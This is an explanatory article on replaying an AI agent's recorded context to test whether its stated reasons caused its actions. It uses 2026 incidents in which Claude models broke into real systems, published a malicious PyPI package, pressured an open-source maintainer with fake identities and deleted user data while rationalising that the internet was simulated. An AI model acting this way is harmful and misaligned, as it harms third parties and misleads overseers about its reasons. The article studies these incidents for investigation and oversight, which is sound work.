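# Replaying an AI agent's recorded context to test the reasons it gave

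## What a replay is and why an agent's stated reasons need testing

Replay is a method for finding out why an AI agent did something. An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result. The software that runs the agent stores the text of every step. After a harmful or surprising action, investigators can restart the model from an earlier point in that record. They do this many times, first with the record unchanged and then with something in it altered. They can estimate how likely the action was from the unchanged runs, and whether the agent's stated reason influenced it by comparing the two sets of runs.

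Why anyone would go to this trouble is easiest to see from a correction that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made in 2026 to its own account of a set of security incidents. The first account came on 30 July, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during what should have been sealed-off exercises. The prompt had told them they had no internet access, and so, Anthropic wrote, Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation". It judged the incidents closer to a failure of operations, and of the software around the models, than to a failure of the models' alignment. (The account did make an exception, even then, for the oldest of the three models, which had recognised its target as real and carried on.)

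A month later, Anthropic was less sure. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, and left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were online. In September, Anthropic corrected its earlier account in a long assessment, which Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, counted among the year's more uncomfortable publications from a major lab. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The models had repeatedly written that the internet they were using was simulated. Anthropic had inferred that they believed this and that the belief explained the attacks, without testing either inference.

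### The incidents

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner, Irregular, built. Each evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A misconfiguration had left the models with access to the internet, and the prompts set no limits on where they could look. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in the released products.

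Claude Mythos 5 settled on a plan that used PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. It spent most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. It eventually published a malicious package. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all fifteen belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that on the real internet this would be a real attack and not okay. It then argued against this concern, citing among its reasons that the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.

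The second model, an internal research model that Anthropic has not named, lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model reached the public internet, tested whether what it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into third-party systems. Much later it came across the name of a real company, declared it out of scope, and stopped. In July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign, but its later replays made the stop look more like luck.

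Claude Opus 4.7 was targeting a fictional company whose name nearly matched a real company's. In four separate runs, it found the real company's web application and attacked it. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records in bulk and deleted an account. The model described the site as real in its reasoning, but said it was allowed to continue because the site had to be part of the exercise, given that it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. Anthropic has since found one more case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked third parties in January 2026, but has examined it only briefly.

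A separate incident, which Anthropic does not count among its own, took place in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Internet access was deliberate in this case. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise by seven models and counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning characters in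 the exercise. AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, a more careful position than Anthropic had taken a few days earlier.

### How a run proceeds, and why it can come out differently

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer asks for her money back on a pair of headphones. The agent looks up the order, which is 45 days old, and opens the shop's policy, which allows refunds for 30 days. The order record also flags her as a frequent returner. The agent writes "the policy allows 30 days, so I have to decline" and sends the refusal.

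The transcript of such a run records, in order, the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' results. The reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts is its chain of thought. All the text the model receives at a given step is its context. The model carries no separate memory from one step to the next. If a run exceeds the model's length limit, the software replaces the older part of the context with a compaction summary, and the model continues from that. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 run.

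Everything that shaped the refusal must have come from the model's fixed parameters, the context, or chance. An investigator who has the same model and the full context can restore the first two exactly, which makes replay possible.

Chance comes in because of the way a language model writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each possible next token *i* the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

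*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. *T* is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can often choose. Suppose the refund agent is about to write the word that decides the request, and the only candidates are "decline", with a score of 2, and "approve", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent declines 73% of the time. At 0.5 it declines 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. In theory, the chance of declining approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, but the output of hosted models can vary even then.

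A real decision takes hundreds or thousands of such draws, and each one becomes part of the context for all later ones. One different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different line of argument and a different action. The transcript of an incident therefore records only one of many possible runs. Investigators can't tell from the transcript alone whether the agent would have done the same thing 99 times in 100 or whether its action was a fluke.

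### Reasons before the act, reasons after it, and three questions about both

The refund agent gave its reason before it acted, so the sentence about 30 days was already in the context when the model wrote the refusal and could have influenced it. If a manager asks the agent the next morning why it declined, the model reads the transcript, including its own refusal, and writes an answer. That answer comes too late to have influenced the refusal. The model has no private record of the earlier decision. It has only the text that any outside reader would have, which it interprets using its parameters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, argues that such answers are unlikely to reflect real introspection, and that a wish to please the questioner or plain invention can shape them.

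Even when a chain of thought comes before a decision, the reasoning may not have caused the decision. Other parts of the context may have already made it almost certain.

One can ask whether a stated reason of either kind is true, whether the model held it, and whether it changed the action. The refund agent's reason is true, because the policy does say 30 days. Whether the model "held" it is harder to determine, because that concerns something inside the model. Investigators approach this question by checking the consistency of the model's answers or by using tools that try to read its internal activity. Whether the reason changed the action depends on what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the agent would have paid if the policy had allowed 60 days.

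Whether a stated reason is true, whether the agent believed it, and whether it caused the action are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. The policy may say 30 days, for example, but the agent may have refused because of the frequent-returner flag, which it never mentioned. Mythos 5's stated reason was false, since the internet was real, but that doesn't settle whether the model believed it or whether it would have stopped had it believed otherwise. Anthropic's July account had in effect answered yes to both.

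Järviniemi and colleagues asked similar questions about the AISI incident. They looked at how consistently Mythos 5 made its false statements about the maintainers, how the statements related to its choice to attack, and whether they were a reasonable inference from the information it had. The third question is useful because a false reason can be a reasonable mistake. In July, for example, Anthropic thought its models had been "arguably" reasonable in taking the real internet for a simulation. Replay most directly tests whether the reason changed the action.

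### What researchers already knew about stated reasons

Doubts about chains of thought predate agents that run for a day at a time. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reports what actually influenced the output. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into the prompts of reasoning tasks, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions for models trained to reason at length. In the cases where the hint changed the answer, most chains of thought were unfaithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

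*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) recounts both studies and repeats the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. On average, these models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers more often than the models in the earlier studies did, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of those that appealed to the user's opinion. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap that large is a good reason to keep the full chain of thought and not just the agent's closing message.

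These are exam questions, a long way from an agent 1,400 actions into a task. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, came somewhat closer by studying language models playing poker against each other. Wang separated the step from reasoning to announced decision from the step from announced decision to action. The models nearly always carried out the decision they had announced, with a mismatch of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The first step was less reliable. In one hand Haiku put its chance of winning at 42%, worked out that it needed 16.7% to break even, restated the rule that a margin above five points means raise, and then announced a call because its hand looked marginal. About a third of Haiku's interpretable errors were of this type, and 99.5% of those erred towards caution, so something outside the stated rule was pushing the decision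 in one direction.

Wang's study also shows that some apparent unfaithfulness is measurement error. When a simple program tried to extract the model's announced decisions from free text, the mismatch between those decisions and its actions appeared to be 22 to 26%. Most of that came from the program misreading passages in which the model had weighed several options.

A chain of thought still has some value as evidence. Even after the correction, Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But a faithful reason and an unfaithful one can look identical in writing.

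### The procedure in five steps

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. One of their examples is MAST, a catalogue of 14 ways in which agent systems fail, compiled from 150 transcripts. The catalogue includes lapses in verification, but these were also frequent in successful runs. To learn whether such a lapse caused a particular run to fail, someone has to remove it and let the run continue.

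Applied to the refund agent, the procedure goes like this.

1. Choose a fork point, the place in the transcript from which to restart the model. Here it should fall after the agent has read the order and the policy but before it has written any reasoning. One step later, the sentence about 30 days would already be in the context and would contradict any change to the policy.
2. Restore the context. The model gets exactly the text it had at that point, under the same settings.
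3. Resample, which means running the model again and again from the fork point, and count how often it declines. This rate is the baseline.
4. Edit one thing and resample again. The investigator changes 30 days to 60 in the policy and leaves every other word alone.
5. Compare the two rates.

Suppose the shop does this with 100 runs each time, then makes a second edit that removes the frequent-returner flag and puts the policy back to 30 days.

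| Context at the fork point | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 80 |
| Policy allows 60 days | 78 |
| Frequent-returner flag removed | 15 |

With samples of this size chance alone can easily produce a gap of several points, so 80 against 78 is no detectable difference. The agent cited the policy and would have refused at about the same rate under a policy that allowed the refund. The flag, which it never mentioned, made a very large difference. Had refusals dropped to 5 after the policy edit, the stated reason would have come out of the test well. (Real cases are often messier. Two reasons may each be enough to produce the action, for example, and then removing either one changes nothing.)

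*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replay to improve how agents manage their context, expresses the same idea in symbols. The original context at the decision is *c*, and the changed one is Edit(*c*). The tester draws *N* actions from the model given *c* and *N* given Edit(*c*), then compares the two sets. The run up to that point stays fixed. Restarting the whole task would take more computation, and the results would be hard to interpret because two full runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

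A transcript records only one sample of what the agent might have done, so investigators still need a baseline, though they will be most tempted to skip this step because the transcript seems to provide it. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing failed runs, uses a placebo as the baseline. To test whether an action caused a failure, it restores the state before the action, substitutes a different one, and lets the agent continue. It also repeats this procedure with the agent's original action, drawing fresh samples of what follows. If the agent now succeeds half the time with its original action, a success after the substitution is weak evidence that the substitute helped, so the protocol measures the substitute's effect by the difference between the two success rates.

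Comparing rates also limits the effect of counting errors. Thousands of replays are too many for people to read, so investigators usually have another model, called a grader, sort them into those that continue the action and those that stop. If the grader mistakes one refusal in ten for a continuation, every rate in the table above is off. But as long as it errs in the same way whichever policy the agent saw, its mistakes won't create a difference where there was none. For this reason, Anthropic puts the most confidence in results that compare a grader's output across conditions and advises more caution with any single rate.

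## What the record must contain, and what follows when parts are missing

Restoring the context can be hard because the software that runs an agent assembles it anew for every request, from pieces stored in different places. Many logs contain only some of those pieces.

A chat window shows very little of what a replay needs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an interaction log, which holds the prompts and replies, from a runtime trace, which holds each tool call with its arguments and shows which of the available files and skills the agent loaded. A replay needs both. An agent may have twenty instruction files available but load only two, and only the text of those two could have reached the model.

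### The records that restore a fork point

| Record | What it does in a replay |
|---|---|
| Assembled prompt | Gives the exact text of the request, in order, after the software has filled in its templates |
| System prompt | Carries the operator's standing instructions, such as the refund agent's role and limits |
| Tool definitions | Tell the model which actions exist. An agent with no tool for passing a case to a person cannot choose to pass it on |
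| Tool results in full | Hold the evidence the agent acted on, such as the order and the policy |
| Chain of thought | Supplies earlier reasoning that was still in the context |
| Sampling settings | Fix the temperature and so the spread of outputs |
| Model identifier | Picks out the exact version of the model, where a product name may cover several |
| Memory files | Bring in notes from earlier sessions |
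| Compaction summaries | Stand in for everything the software has removed from the context |
| State of outside systems | Determines what the next tool call will return |

A complete copy of the assembled prompt already contains most of the other text in the table. Many teams instead store a reference, such as a template's name and version, and expect to rebuild the text later. They can do this only while someone still has the template, the code that filled it in and the data that went into it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a guide to a recorder for agent runs, notes that agents assemble prompts from registries and call models whose weights and routing change without notice. It concludes that running the agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

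Few trace formats keep everything. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), which is about testing the servers that run models, compared several formats and found none that kept enough content to resend an agent's requests word for word. Its own format does, because each entry holds the complete input and output messages, the tool definitions, the request settings, the token counts and the times. The accompanying release covers 10,056 sessions and 241,674 model calls. It was made to generate realistic server traffic, but anyone with access to the same models could use the files to resample individual steps.

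*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a lighter record. The software writes an entry whenever information moves, for example when it assembles or compacts the context or writes to memory. Each entry holds identifiers and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, while the text itself stays in a separate store. At an illustrative 512 bytes per entry, a run with a thousand entries produces about half a megabyte. Nobody can turn a hash back into the text, so a team that lets the separate store expire can still check a candidate text against the hash but has nothing to replay.

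### Four grades of replay

In its weakest sense, replay means reading the record back without running the model. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents inside other programs, uses the word for a timeline of structured events that an auditor can step through. Reading back can show what the agent did, what it had read by then and what reason it wrote down. That is enough for some purposes. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an auditor can trace why an organisation adopted a result without repeating the model's output, as long as the record links the result to its inputs, tool interactions and checks. But reading back cannot show what the refund agent would have done under a 60-day policy.

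Even this grade has patchy support. A paper on the recorder mentioned above, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), surveyed the documentation of eleven tools in June 2026 and found none that could reconstruct a recorded run from stored evidence protected against tampering. (The paper was presenting a competing tool, so it had an interest in a strict standard.)

Resampling one step requires the full context and the same model, but no working tools, because the replay ends once the model has chosen its next action. Resampling can show how likely that action was and whether editing the context changes that likelihood. But some decisions take more than one step. If the refund agent's next action is to look up the customer's history, a one-step replay doesn't show whether the agent would pay the refund or refuse it.

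Stored tool results let a replay continue when the agent calls a tool. The software finds the same call in the record and returns the recorded result. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that hashes every request and serves the stored response if the hash matches a recorded one. If someone has edited the prompt, the hash no longer matches and the system makes a fresh call. The system stores the model's responses in the same way, so an unedited replay repeats the original run exactly and doesn't show how much the responses vary by chance. Investigators who want a baseline for that variation have to draw new responses from the model and take only the tool results from storage.

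This grade can show whether an agent persists over several steps or turns back, as long as its calls match those in the original run. Once the agent makes a call that isn't in that run, the investigators must end the replay or have another model simulate the result, as Anthropic did.

The fullest grade of replay restarts the whole environment from a snapshot, so that new tool calls return real results. A product whose documentation mentions "checkpoints" may not support this, because the checkpoints built into agent frameworks typically save the conversation, memory and pending steps but not the working files or running programs (*Safe to Resume?*, 2026). *AgentRewind* (2026) adds the files by pairing the context before each model call with a snapshot of the working directory. Restoring the pair removes files the agent has since created, reverses its changes and brings back what it deleted.

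According to *TenonAgent* (2026), saving files alone is enough only if each action runs as a fresh process that has finished, and no later action depends on a background server, an open connection or a live session. For agents that break these conditions, a snapshot must also include the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong and Xu, 2026) presents a system that saves files and process state together and rolls both back in 1.86 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to restore the same moment hundreds of times. Investigators can use such a snapshot to ask whether an agent would eventually have stopped, or what would have happened if it had acted differently.

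A snapshot does not capture the state of outside systems. In *Agent libOS* (2026), restoring a checkpoint does not roll back outside providers. Investigators cannot return PyPI to its state on the day Mythos 5 published its package, and they should not give the model access to the real registry again to see what it does.

### Which way a gap biases the result

A missing text can skew the baseline in either direction. Replays without it make the action look rarer than it was if the text encouraged the action, and more common if the text discouraged it. Investigators often can't tell which it did because they don't have the text, but the kind of gap can suggest an answer.

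Truncated tool results are probably the easiest gap to overlook. Suppose the refund shop's log keeps only the top of each order record, and the frequent-returner flag sits at the bottom. Without knowing it, the investigators would replay the version without the flag, in which the agent refused 15 times in 100 instead of 80. They would conclude that the refusal was a fluke, and they couldn't test the flag because they wouldn't know about it. But if the agent's software shortened the result before the model read it, the short version is the right one to replay.

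Unlogged text has a similar effect. Many agents receive passages that a search component retrieves, or reminders that the software inserts, and a log of the conversation may contain neither. If a retrieved web page held a planted instruction to take the action, a replay without that page would make the baseline rate of the action too low, and investigators might attribute the remaining cases to the model's own tendencies. Leaving out a safety reminder would make the baseline too high.

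A provider may withhold the chain of thought, return a summary of it, or return an encrypted block that the customer's software can send back but the customer can't read. If the model had its earlier reasoning in context and the replay lacks it, the model has to reason from scratch, and an action it had nearly settled on can look undecided. A summary may leave out doubts and detours, which makes the stated reason look more decisive than it was. An encrypted block allows a sound baseline replay but makes replays with edited context unreliable, because the block still contains the original reasoning. For example, if the investigator changes the policy from 30 days to 60 but the block still contains "30 days, so decline", the model may decline because of that old conclusion, and the policy then appears to matter less than it did.

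In simulated cyber exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues used two sets of runs for Mythos 5 and Opus 5: 500 per model with summarised reasoning to count what the models did, and a further 100 per model with full reasoning to study why.

Redaction removes names, credentials and personal details, which in some investigations are the evidence. The attacks by Opus 4.7 depended on a real company having nearly the same name as a fictional one. Replacing both names with "[company]" removes that similarity from the transcript. Bracketed placeholders also look artificial, which may lead a model to treat the scene as staged. That could make it more willing to attack, or more careful if it suspects its conduct is being tested. For the AISI incident, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts under agreed terms, and Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results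 on those transcripts.

Compaction raises a different problem. If the fork point comes after a compaction, the summary is what the model had, and a replay from it is faithful even if the earlier text is gone. The loss matters when investigators want to fork from an earlier point, or to learn whether the summary dropped a rule or turned a guess into a fact. (The summary in the AISI case called real people personas, and the investigators replaced such wording before their experiments.)

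Anthropic's investigation suggests that a model's answers can depend heavily on a summary. Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might fell to near zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. The chart alone can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of other changes during the run. Still, an investigator who replaced a lost summary with their own could overestimate or underestimate how often the model would have acknowledged the possibility.

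### Reasoning under a gap

When part of the context is missing, investigators can write several plausible versions of it and replay each one. Within each version, they run the baseline and the edit with the same reconstructed text. If version *k* gives a baseline rate *b*ₖ and a rate *e*ₖ after the edit, the estimated effect of the edit is

*d*ₖ = *b*ₖ − *e*ₖ

and the investigators report the smallest and largest *d*ₖ. They should write the versions before seeing any results and include at least one that they expect to overturn their conclusion. The range covers only the versions somebody thought of, so it isn't a guarantee.

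In the refund example, the shop has found that the policy the agent cited made little difference. It then discovers that its log cut off the end of the order record, just after the flag. Staff know that the missing part sometimes holds a note about the customer, so they try three versions of the record, estimating each rate from 100 runs.

| Possible end of the order record | Refusals, 30-day policy | Refusals, 60-day policy | Difference |
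|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| "Customer for ten years" | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| "Disputed an earlier refund" | 93 | 92 | 1 |

The baseline now ranges from 62 to 93, so the shop can no longer say precisely how likely the refusal was. But its conclusion about the stated reason still holds, because changing the policy had no detectable effect whatever the note said. However, 100 runs could miss an effect of ten points.

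Suppose instead that the order record is complete, but the software also retrieved a passage from the staff handbook and logged only that it had done so. It could have retrieved any of three passages.

| Possible handbook passage | Refusals, 30-day policy | Refusals, 60-day policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to greet customers | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Apply the refund window strictly and ignore account flags | 95 | 6 | 89 |
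| Refuse flagged customers whatever the order's age | 97 | 97 | 0 |

The conclusion doesn't hold here, because the stated reason made either no difference or nearly all the difference, depending on the contents of a passage nobody kept. Averaging the three differences would hide this. The policy's effect can be narrowed only to somewhere between 0 and 89 points.

The shop may still be able to narrow the range. If the log holds a hash of the passage, the shop can hash every passage in a dated copy of the handbook and look for a match. A recorded token count is weaker evidence but would rule out passages of the wrong length.

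Investigators can also compare possible versions of the missing text by how often each one reproduces what happened. Suppose two versions seem equally plausible before any replays, and the agent refuses in 80% of replays under one and 4% under the other. Because the recorded agent refused, the first version is 20 times as likely as the second. It would be circular, however, to discard the second version and then cite the 80% as proof that the refusal was no fluke, since the first version was chosen because it reproduced the refusal.

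### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (Annex III), and systems that are regulated products or safety components of them (Annex I). A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside both groups.

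The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, or monitoring its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. Article 19, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

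None of these three articles applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The rules will cover systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

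It is less clear when Article 73, on serious incidents, starts to apply. An online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two postponed dates. The bank's dates look like the better practical guide. Although the postponement doesn't mention Article 73, it covers the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 applies only to providers of those systems.

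Once the duty applies, a provider will generally have 15 days to report, or ten or two days in certain grave cases, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider may file an incomplete report first and finish it later. That seems wise, since Anthropic published its first account in July and its resampling results only in September. The provider must also investigate without delay, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Replaying a separate copy should be compatible with this rule, but overwriting the only copy of an agent's memory files without telling them first could well breach it.

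A log that complies with the Act would permit a replay only if the provider chose to record much more than the text clearly requires. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) interprets Article 12 broadly, as requiring enough traceability to reconstruct how the system functioned, but notes that the Act defines no mechanism for proving which version of a model was running. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide observes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A list of times, tool names and outcomes might therefore comply, but it could only be read back, not replayed. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still fail to support a finding about human oversight. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when several agents share a task,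 no single log captures the whole decision.

The limit to logs under the provider's control also matters, because a company that builds an agent on someone else's model may never hold the full chain of thought. Where the provider also developed the model, the July regulation could help. In most such cases, it lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to retain all the data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. But an order can't recover what the company has already deleted, and six months can be too short a time to keep records. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained the January 2026 incident, and the company found it only in August. If Anthropic had kept its transcripts for only six months, it would have deleted the record of that incident before then.

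## Estimating how likely the action was

If the action occurs in *k* of *n* replays from the unedited context, the baseline is *k*/*n*. Calculating this is easier than deciding what to count, or remembering that someone picked this transcript because something unusual happened in it.

### What counts as the action

A replay almost never repeats the recorded action word for word, so investigators have to decide which actions count as the same. For the refund agent, any message declining the refund clearly counts. Offering store credit or passing the case to a colleague is harder to classify. Investigators should settle such cases before they see results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever definition supports the conclusion they prefer.

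Järviniemi and colleagues had a grader sort their replays of the AISI incident into five categories, which they then merged into two. "Continuing the attack" covered completing a harmful step against the maintainer, attempting one, or preparing for one. Across ten models and varying amounts of added clarification, 42% of 2,250 replays continued the attack. In the others, the models typically did not undo the harm already done to the maintainer, so many of those replays would count as failures if models were also expected to undo it.

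In Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the rate is about three times as high when every action against the real company's site counts as when only the more serious ones do. From the unedited record, the model acted against the site in about 69% of replays. In 48% it only read pages or user data, and in 21% it went further and changed data, tried to get past a login or scanned the site.

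The length of each replay also affects the estimate. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it committed to publishing its package. In single-turn replays, the model went ahead about 77% of the time. A separate experiment from the same point used five-turn replays and counted actions outside the sandbox, which occurred in about 45% of them. Longer replays give a model more chances to act, so the gap probably comes from what each experiment counted.

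### From a count to an interval

A second batch of replays would give a slightly different count. If each replay has the same chance *p* of producing the action and the replays are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution. Several formulas turn a count into a range of plausible values for *p*. The Wilson interval works well even for small samples:

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

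Here *p̂* is the observed rate *k*/*n*, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The refund agent's 80 refusals in 100 replays give an interval of 71% to 87%. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%), with an interval of 4% to 30%.

If the action never occurs, the observed rate is zero but the true chance may not be. The probability of seeing no such action in *n* replays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

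*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the action appears in none of 25 replays, the upper bound on its true rate is about 11%. The bound is roughly 3/*n* for *n* replays, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 replays without the action. The same reasoning gives a lower bound when the action appears in every replay. With 16 clarifications added to the context, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%.

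An upper bound of 11% may be enough to explain one incident, but it would do little to reassure a shop whose agent handles a thousand refunds a day.

### The chance from the fork point and the chance from the start

A baseline describes what the model does given everything that has already happened. The refund agent refuses 80% of the time once it has read a flagged customer's order and a policy that rules her out. Its refusal rate over all customers could be far lower. Written out, the chance of the action from the start of the task is

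*P*(action) = Σₕ *P*(*h*) × *P*(action | *h*)

where *h* runs over all the histories the agent could have by that stage. Replays from one fork point estimate *P*(action | *h*) for a single history. They provide no information about how often the agent gets there.

The AISI incident shows how much the rate in replays can differ from the rate across complete runs. In replays from just before the malicious code submission, Mythos 5 continued almost every time, even after many clarifications. But it took unsanctioned actions in only 9 of its 43 complete runs, or 21%, with an interval of 11% to 35%. AISI found such actions in 10 runs in total, one of which was by GPT-5.6 Sol.

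This comparison is rough because the nine runs include any unsanctioned action, while the replays were about one attack. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages with instructions that later agents found and used, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits.

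Simulated runs of whole tasks give different figures. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs across the 100 invented scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues used. Each scenario opened with a summary of failed attempts, so the model started partway through the task. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic thinks a fixed environment would have produced a lower rate, because the model running the simulation was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The 21%, 60% and 82% figures for Mythos 5 come from different situations and use different definitions of harm.

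Investigators can also overestimate how common an action is because they study runs that went wrong. Suppose an agent reaches a tempting situation in 10% of its runs on a task, and misbehaves in 80% of those runs and 2% of the rest. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. But if investigators replay only the runs with misbehaviour, about 82% of those runs will come from the tempting situation, and the average rate across replays will be about 66%. Each replay result would be correct for its own fork point, but the average would be almost seven times the agent's overall rate.

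To get the general rate, investigators also need the uneventful runs of the same task. The 141,000 transcripts Anthropic scanned cover many models and exercises, so dividing the six runs in its first three incidents by that total would not give the chance of an attack for any one model or exercise.

Choosing the fork point can introduce a similar bias. Suppose investigators try 20 points with 25 replays each, and the true rate is 40% at all of them. The highest of the 20 results will typically be near 58% by chance alone. If they want to report the most alarming point, they should first run a new set of replays there and use only the new count.

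### A decision to stop that rarely recurred

Selection can flatter a model as well, as the internal research model's decision to stop shows. Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised a real company and let each replay run for up to 10 actions, with simulated tool results. The model stopped in only 5.5% of them. (Edits to the evidence or to the model's reasoning could move this rate to 0% or 100%.)

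The recorded stop was therefore a rare outcome for that stretch of the run. Whether the model would have stopped eventually is a different matter. Imagine it continuing through 12 windows of 10 actions, with a 5.5% chance of stopping in each. If the windows are independent, the chance that it stops somewhere along the way is

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹² ≈ 49%

Suppose instead that something early in each continuation determines how open the model is to doubt. In one in ten continuations, the model has a 55% chance of stopping in each window, and in the rest it never stops. The rate in the first window is still 5.5%, but after 12 windows only about 10% of the continuations have stopped. In the most extreme case, all the stops happen in the first window, and the total stays at 5.5%. Anthropic raises both possibilities and is unsure which is more likely.

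Longer replays could help settle this. Investigators would take the replays that did not stop in the first 10 actions and count how many stop in the next 10. Under independence, the rate would again be 5.5%. In the example with one receptive continuation in ten, it would fall to about 2.6%, because many receptive continuations would already have stopped. Telling these rates apart takes roughly 700 replays per window, and later windows depend increasingly on simulated results.

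Compounding also magnifies sampling error. If the 5.5% had come from 11 stops in 200 replays, for example, its confidence interval would be about 3% to 10%. Over 12 independent windows, the chance of at least one stop would then range from 31% to 70%.

The same model's earlier mistake was much more likely than its unusual recovery. It had deliberated for about 50,000 tokens before deciding that the internet was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this deliberation, the model concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated.

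Multiplying the two rates would not give the chance that the model makes the mistake and then fails to stop, because the 5.5% applies only to the one history that led to that company's name. In another replay, the same mistake might have led the model to different systems, with clearer or fainter signs that they were real.

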